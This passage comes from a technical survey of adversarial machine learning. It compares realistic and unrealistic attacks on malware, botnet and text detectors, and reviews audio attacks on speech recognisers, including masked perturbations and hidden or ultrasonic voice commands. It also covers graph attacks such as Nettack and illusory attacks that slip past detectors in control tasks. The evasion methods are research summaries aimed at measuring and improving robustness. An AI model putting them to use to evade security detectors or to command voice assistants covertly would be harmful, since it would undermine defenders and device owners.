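*DroidBreaker* (2026) accepts that changes must be practical and preserve what the app does, but argues that the other two conditions, robustness to preprocessing and plausibility, shouldn't be strict requirements. Earlier work dismissed some attacks because simple preprocessing would defeat them, but *DroidBreaker* says that no machine-learning malware detector has included that preprocessing. It also points out that nobody had tested plausibility empirically, and cites Gilmer and colleagues' argument that malware can take any form that still runs.

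This seems right for measuring the risk to detectors in use today. The stricter conditions are more useful for predicting which attacks would still work after a defender responds, since preprocessing is one of the easier defences to add.

### Does training on impossible examples help?

Realistic attacks are slow because they have to satisfy rules or build and test real objects. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, found them between 3.8 and 22,650 times slower than unrealistic ones. They tested in three domains whether training a model on unrealistic attacks would protect it against realistic ones. Within each domain, training on realistic attacks and training on unrealistic attacks used the same number of examples.

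For text, the realistic attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap words for synonyms. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters, producing phrases such as "pKorly executed comedy". A spelling corrector undid 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successes but only 7.3% of TextFooler's. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the realistic attack was FENCE, which changes the features of network traffic but keeps them consistent. The unrealistic attack was PGD, and none of its examples obeyed the rules for valid traffic.

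For Windows malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters files and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. The researchers compared it with PGD and with two versions of a search called MoEvA2, one that applies declared rules about the features and one that does not.

The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attacks. The column for unrealistic training uses DeepWordBug for text and PGD for the rest.

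| Data and realistic attack | No adversarial training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Film reviews, PWWS | 12.2% | 19.6% | 27.5% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Offensive tweets, PWWS | 18.5% | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| News topics, PWWS | 32.4% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
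| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot botnet, FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

#### Text: partial protection

DeepWordBug training helped in every case, but always less than TextFooler training. The gap was widest on offensive tweets, at 24 points. Training for up to 20 rounds instead of five, with a new set of examples in nearly every round, didn't close the gap.

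The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are debatable. Readers in other studies often found that TextFooler had changed the text's meaning, and people who want to get abuse past a filter may be willing to misspell it. The result still shows that training on one kind of edit gives limited protection against another.

#### Botnets: full protection

PGD training protected the botnet detectors completely, although its examples described impossible traffic. (Other passages in the paper give slightly lower figures, including 99.7%.) It also reduced performance on unmodified traffic less than FENCE training did. One score measures how well a detector ranks botnet traffic above normal traffic, where 50 is guessing. On Virut, this score fell from 80.0 to 78.8 after PGD training and to 71.9 after FENCE training.

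The success is less surprising because FENCE also keeps its total change within an L2 limit. It searches only the valid records inside a ball, while PGD searches the whole ball, and a model that resists everything in a ball also resists the valid records in it. Both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port. An attacker who made larger changes to the traffic would be a harder test. FENCE changes features rather than the traffic itself, though its designers say its results can always be turned back into traffic.

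#### Malware: no protection

On Windows malware, PGD training raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, and training with either version of MoEvA2 lowered it slightly. All the examples from the version constrained by the declared rules satisfied them, compared with 2% from the other version, but the rules made no useful difference. Using 6,000 training examples instead of 1,500 didn't help either.

The unrealistic changes were far too small to match AIMED's. Dyrmishi and colleagues divided the size of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest correctly classified example of the other class. This ratio averaged 42.26 for AIMED and about 0.02 for the unrealistic changes. The unrealistic changes also pointed in different directions from AIMED's, with an average cosine similarity of 0.39, where 1 would mean the same direction.

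The researchers conclude that unrealistic examples help if they resemble realistic ones in direction, size and the features they change. This explains the malware result well, but it doesn't clearly explain why training worked completely on the Neris botnet and helped only a little on film reviews. The similarity in direction was almost the same for both, at 0.88 for Neris and 0.89 for film reviews. On Neris, FENCE's changes were also about four times as large as PGD's by the same measure.

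The malware result isn't general either. In Erdemir and colleagues' tests, norm-ball training raised the detection of altered PDF malware from 11.1% to 87.4%. The PDF detector was a neural network with 135 features, and PGD examples were computed against it throughout training. The Windows detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, with 24,222 features. A random forest has no gradients for PGD to follow, so the researchers computed the examples on a separate neural network and retrained the forest on them. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

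### When the cheap test would be justified

A norm-ball test can be useful even if it produces impossible records or programs, as the botnet study shows, as long as it predicts how models do against attacks that people could carry out. Researchers could check whether it does by scoring, say, 20 detectors for the same task under PGD and under several realistic attacks. If the rankings largely agreed, developers could use PGD to discard weak models and save the slow attacks for the rest. At the speeds Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for malware, 6,000 examples take about 12 seconds with PGD and just over three days with AIMED.

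The rankings should also agree for attacks that were not used to choose the ball. In one Windows malware test, Erdemir and colleagues limited training to the features that the test attacks were known to change. They present this as a best case, and a new attack might change other features.

It would also help to know how many working examples lie inside the ball, which researchers who already have a realistic attack can find by measuring the distance from each successful example to its original. If nearly all the distances are within the budget, as they may have been for the botnets, the ball covers the known threat. Otherwise, a larger ball might cover it. But for the Windows malware, a ball large enough to hold AIMED's changes would extend dozens of times as far as the nearest harmless program, so a detector that gave the same answer throughout the ball would have to call harmless programs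 malicious.

If the budget is meant to represent changes a reviewer would overlook, it must be tested with reviewers. Loan officers or fraud analysts could examine a mix of real and altered records, without seeing the originals, and mark the ones they would query. If they noticed a change that created an impossible ratio but missed a change of the same size that kept the record consistent, a limit on distance alone would be the wrong rule for these records.

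## Can a norm ball describe changes to sound, graphs and sequences?

The norm ball suits images because pixel values can change by any small amount, a person can look at the whole image, and a small enough change doesn't alter the correct answer. Sound, graphs and sequences of observations each meet only some of these conditions.

### Sound: equal changes are not equally audible

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second of speech, each between −32,768 and 32,767. An attacker can use the gradient of a speech recogniser's loss to change every number slightly, so the min-max problem used for images also applies to sound.

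Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, limited the loudness of the change δ relative to the recording x, in decibels:

20 · log₁₀( max |δᵢ| / max |xᵢ| ).

Carlini and Wagner used an L-infinity limit that scales with the recording's peak amplitude. At −20 decibels a change can reach a tenth of that peak, and at −40 a hundredth. Their attack kept lowering the limit until it could find no successful change. For each of 100 recordings, it made DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser, produce all ten of the wrong phrases they tried. The average change was −31 decibels, or about 2.8% of the peak. They accepted that the measure might be imperfect, but expected people not to hear a small enough change.

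People often heard these changes, because how audible a sound is depends on what else is playing. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used frequency masking, in which a loud tone hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, and calculated how much it hides.

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second, and measure the power at each frequency.
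2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that are loud enough to hear and are the loudest sound in their part of the spectrum.
3. Estimate how loud another sound could be at each nearby frequency before people would hear it over the masker.
4. Combine these estimates with the quietest level people can hear in silence. The result is a masking threshold θ(k) for each frequency k.

If p(k) is the power of the change at frequency k, the attack minimises

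loss toward the chosen phrase + α · average of max( p(k) − θ(k), 0 ).

The attack does not penalise sound below the threshold. It first finds a small change within an L-infinity limit that fools the recogniser, then drops that limit and pushes the change below the threshold. It raises the penalty's weight, α, while the recogniser is still fooled and lowers α when it isn't.

The thresholds still define a norm ball, although Qin and colleagues present them as a departure from the usual norms. The ball limits the size of each frequency component of the change, with a different limit for each frequency and each recording. If the threshold is 40 decibels higher at one frequency than at another, the change can be 100 times as large there. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) had already used hearing thresholds like those in MP3 encoding.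 Some later work kept the plain limit, including *WaveGuard* (2021), a defence that measures changes to the waveform in L-infinity.

#### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed simple checks, and asked each to judge 20 clips or pairs of clips through headphones. Participants could replay a clip as often as they liked, and each answered one of three questions.

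| Question | Unaltered clips | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (share saying yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two sounds more natural? (share choosing the original) | 50% expected by chance | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (share hearing a difference) | 15% | 76% | 24% |

For single clips, d′ was about 1.3 for the older attack and 0.14 for the masked one, where 0 means people can't tell the difference. When people could compare the masked version with the original, they still preferred the original two times out of three, so the masked changes, though hard to notice, are not strictly imperceptible.

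This holds only if the attacker can send the file directly to the recogniser. When Qin and colleagues simulated playing the clips aloud in a room, the masked attack never worked. They then searched for changes that would survive the echoes of many simulated rooms. With masking, about half of these attacks succeeded, but 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for unaltered clips. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) builds masking and simulated rooms into the search from the start instead of in a second stage.

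#### Commands that people hear but don't understand

An attacker may not need to hide a sound if people can't understand it. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues created noises that phones interpret as commands but are unintelligible to people. According to Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017), both people and phones understood a normal "OK, Google" about 90% of the time. People understood the processed version about 20% of the time, and phones 95%. The method worked less well for "Turn on airplane mode", where the phone's accuracy fell from 75% to 45%.

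Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, fooled all 12 models they tried, seven of them proprietary, using only general knowledge of how such systems process sound. Their demonstration page doesn't reveal what the commands say, because listeners who know the words hear them immediately. So whether a command is hidden depends partly on what the listener expects.

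A norm can't describe these attacks, because the noise doesn't have to resemble any original recording. The strength of a sound is also a poor guide to what people hear. *DolphinAttack* (2017) transmits commands as ultrasound, which is too high-pitched for people to hear however strong it is, and the microphone's circuits convert them back into ordinary speech signals.

Gilmer and colleagues say it depends on the setting whether someone at home would find a brief, unintelligible noise more suspicious than a slightly altered recording. They also point out that a voice assistant may confirm a command aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind that reply probably has little reason to disguise the command.

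### Graphs: nobody looks at the whole input

A graph consists of nodes linked by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network can predict a paper's topic from the words in its abstract and from the papers it is linked to. An attacker adds or removes edges, as a spammer might add fake friends on a social network.

An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so it can't change by a small amount. A person also can't look over a network of thousands of nodes and notice one extra edge. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, therefore had to define an unnoticeable change. Their attack, Nettack, limits the number of changed edges and features, which is an L0 limit. In their main tests, the limit was the target node's original degree (its number of edges) plus two.

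They also required the altered graph to keep a similar degree distribution. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree d falls roughly in proportion to d^−α. The test fits α to the original graph, to the altered graph and to both together, then computes

Λ = 2 · [ ℓ(original) + ℓ(altered) − ℓ(both together) ],

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits. Λ is zero if one curve fits both graphs as well as two separate curves do. Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. Two independent samples from the same distribution would fail this test 95% of the time.

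The test is less strict than it sounds, because the altered graph is a near-copy of the original rather than an independent sample. Cora-ML, one of the citation networks tested, has 2,810 papers, and adding five edges to one paper changes the degrees of only six papers. The test did restrain the attack, though. Without it, the degree distribution drifted further from the original as the changes accumulated.

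A second test allows the attack to add a word to a paper only if the word often occurs alongside words the paper already contains. Without this test, Nettack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models. With both tests in place, Nettack cut a standard network's accuracy on the target papers in Cora-ML from 90% to 1%, even after the researchers retrained the network on the altered graph.

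A graph can keep its degree distribution even if its links change completely. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, point out that an attacker can swap the ends of two edges, so that A–B and C–D become A–D and C–B. Every node keeps its degree, so Λ is zero, and repeated swaps can rewire the whole graph. If A has only one link, a single swap can leave it connected only to a paper on a different subject.

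Other researchers have proposed more statistics to check. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) uses degree assortativity, which measures whether nodes tend to link to others of similar degree. *Structack* (2021) also compares how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still relies on Zügner and colleagues' two tests. These statistics might help an automatic detector, but they don't show whether the correct label has stayed the same.

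#### Graphs with a computable right answer

Gosch and colleagues studied the label directly by generating graphs from known rules. They assigned each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes by a fair coin toss, then drew its 21 features from a bell curve centred on a different point for each class. They linked each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if the classes matched and 0.15% if they didn't, so a typical node had about three links to its own class and one to the other. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate which class was more likely for a new node from its features and links, and they used that class as the right label.

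A link to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by 0.63/0.15, or 4.2. Suppose a new node has three links to class A and one to class B. The links favour A by 4.2², or about 18 to 1. If its features favour A by another factor of 1.6, the odds are about 29 to 1. Three extra links to class B divide these odds by 4.2³, or 74, and B becomes about two and a half times as likely as A. (This ignores the much weaker evidence from links that are absent.)

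The table shows how often extra links to the other class changed the right label. The rows differ in how much the features reveal.

| Best possible accuracy from features alone | 1 extra link | 3 extra links | As many as the node's degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.0% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 68.4% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 83.4% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
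| 97.5% | 0.8% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 24.8% |

The last column matches the budget in Zügner and colleagues' main tests. When the links matter most, for nearly every node, some change within that budget alters the node's correct label. The true figures could be higher, because Gosch and colleagues checked only one altered graph per node at each budget, although other ways of choosing the links gave similar results.

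Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust if it keeps its answer after the right label has changed. This is the graph version of an invariance adversarial example. The simplest case is a model that ignores links. Changing links can't affect its answer, so it gets the highest possible robustness score. But its accuracy in the second row of the table could be at most 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for the best model that uses links.

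All the graph networks the researchers tested were over-robust to some degree. For one standard network, with features as weak as in the first row and a budget equal to the node's degree, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness. Adding a step that passes known labels along the links reduced this to 20.9%. The figures depend on the attack. Under Nettack, the same network's share was 11.4%. Under strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not the researchers corrected for changed labels, so existing comparisons may still be useful even if the scores are too high.

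It is less clear how far this applies to real networks. On Cora-ML, the median prediction for a paper with one link survived more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most resistant predictions, but nobody can calculate the right label on that dataset. The right answer also depends on what the label describes. A spammer who adds fake friends is still a spammer, so a model that keeps its answer is right, even if the altered links suggest an honest user. But the same model might misjudge an honest user with similar links.

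### Sequences: each step passes, but the series does not

A robot or a game-playing program receives a series of observations and acts after each one. An attacker who alters the observations usually has a norm limit for each step. For example, if a program balances a pole, the attacker may be allowed to change the reported angle by up to 0.2. Shifting one reading by +0.2 and the next by −0.2 stays within the limit, but makes the pole appear to jump by 0.4 between readings, which a real pole can't do.

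Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit how much the attack changes the statistics of the whole series instead. Let P be the probability distribution of the observations and actions without an attack, and Q the distribution under attack. The attacker lowers the program's reward as far as possible while keeping

KL(P‖Q) = average over P of [ log P − log Q ] ≤ ε.

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, limits how well any detector can do, even one that knows both distributions. If the divergence is zero, no detector can do better than chance. If ε is 0.1 for a whole series, a detector that raises a false alarm on 3% of normal series can catch at most about 17% of attacks.

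Their simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, and the program must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0, but the program then sees the first state two thirds of the time, which reveals the attack over many rounds. A subtler attacker always lies in the first state and half the time in the second. The program then sees the first state 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3, of the time, just as it would without an attack, so the attack is undetectable. It is also less damaging, because the expected reward is 1/3. Every lie by either attacker is as large as it could be, so no limit on individual observations would separate the two.

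#### Detection by software and by people

Franzmeyer and colleagues then attacked programs in four simulated control tasks. They gave each program a detector that was trained on normal behaviour and set to raise false alarms about 3% of the time. The table shows CartPole, where the program balances a pole on a moving cart.

| Attack | Budget per step | Series flagged by the detector | Program's reward |
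|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3.2% | 500 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.05 | 86.9% | 485 |
| Learned attack (SA-MDP) | 0.05 | 80.5% | 9.4 |
| Illusory attack | 0.05 | 1.5% | 12.9 |
| Minimum-norm attack | 0.2 | 100% | 18.3 |
| Learned attack (SA-MDP) | 0.2 | 100% | 9.3 |
| Illusory attack | 0.2 | 3.7% | 11.0 |

The illusory attack obeyed the same norm limit as the others and did almost as much damage as the learned attack, yet the detector hardly ever flagged it. On harder tasks, avoiding detection reduced the damage more. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the learned attack at 0.2 reduced the reward from 2,595 to −1,644, while the illusory attack reduced it to −241.

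The researchers showed ten graduate students a normal video of each of two tasks, then 42 short clips, and asked whether the system in each clip was the same as in the first video. The students rejected 34.2% of the normal clips, 32.4% of those under illusory attacks, 81.4% of those under the learned attack and 83.3% of those under the minimum-norm attack, so the two earlier attacks were clearly visible. The result for illusory attacks is less certain, because a study of ten people could miss a modest difference and some clips lasted only ten frames. Many students were probably also unsure what normal motion looked like, since the group rejected a third of the normal clips.

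Training for robustness inside the norm ball can't fully solve this problem. Randomised smoothing improved performance under the earlier attacks by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05, but by only 15% at 0.2. If an attack leaves no statistical trace, the program can't detect it from its observations and may choose an action that is wrong for the real state. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the sensors and the rest of the system as well as the software.

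### Which assumptions hold

| | Can the input change by small amounts? | Does a person judge the input? | Does the right answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes, if someone is listening | Yes for masked changes, since people should hear the same words |
| Graphs | No, edges are present or absent | No, the whole graph is too large to inspect | Often not at common budgets, at least in synthetic graphs |
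| Sequences | Yes, in the control tasks tested | Sometimes, but a detector can also check the whole series | Yes, because the real state determines the right action |

For sound, the norm ball mainly needs a different shape, with limits based on what people can hear. For sequences, the limit has to cover the whole series instead of each step. Graphs are the hardest case because none of the three assumptions reliably holds, so a limit on edge changes needs a separate argument that those changes don't change the label.
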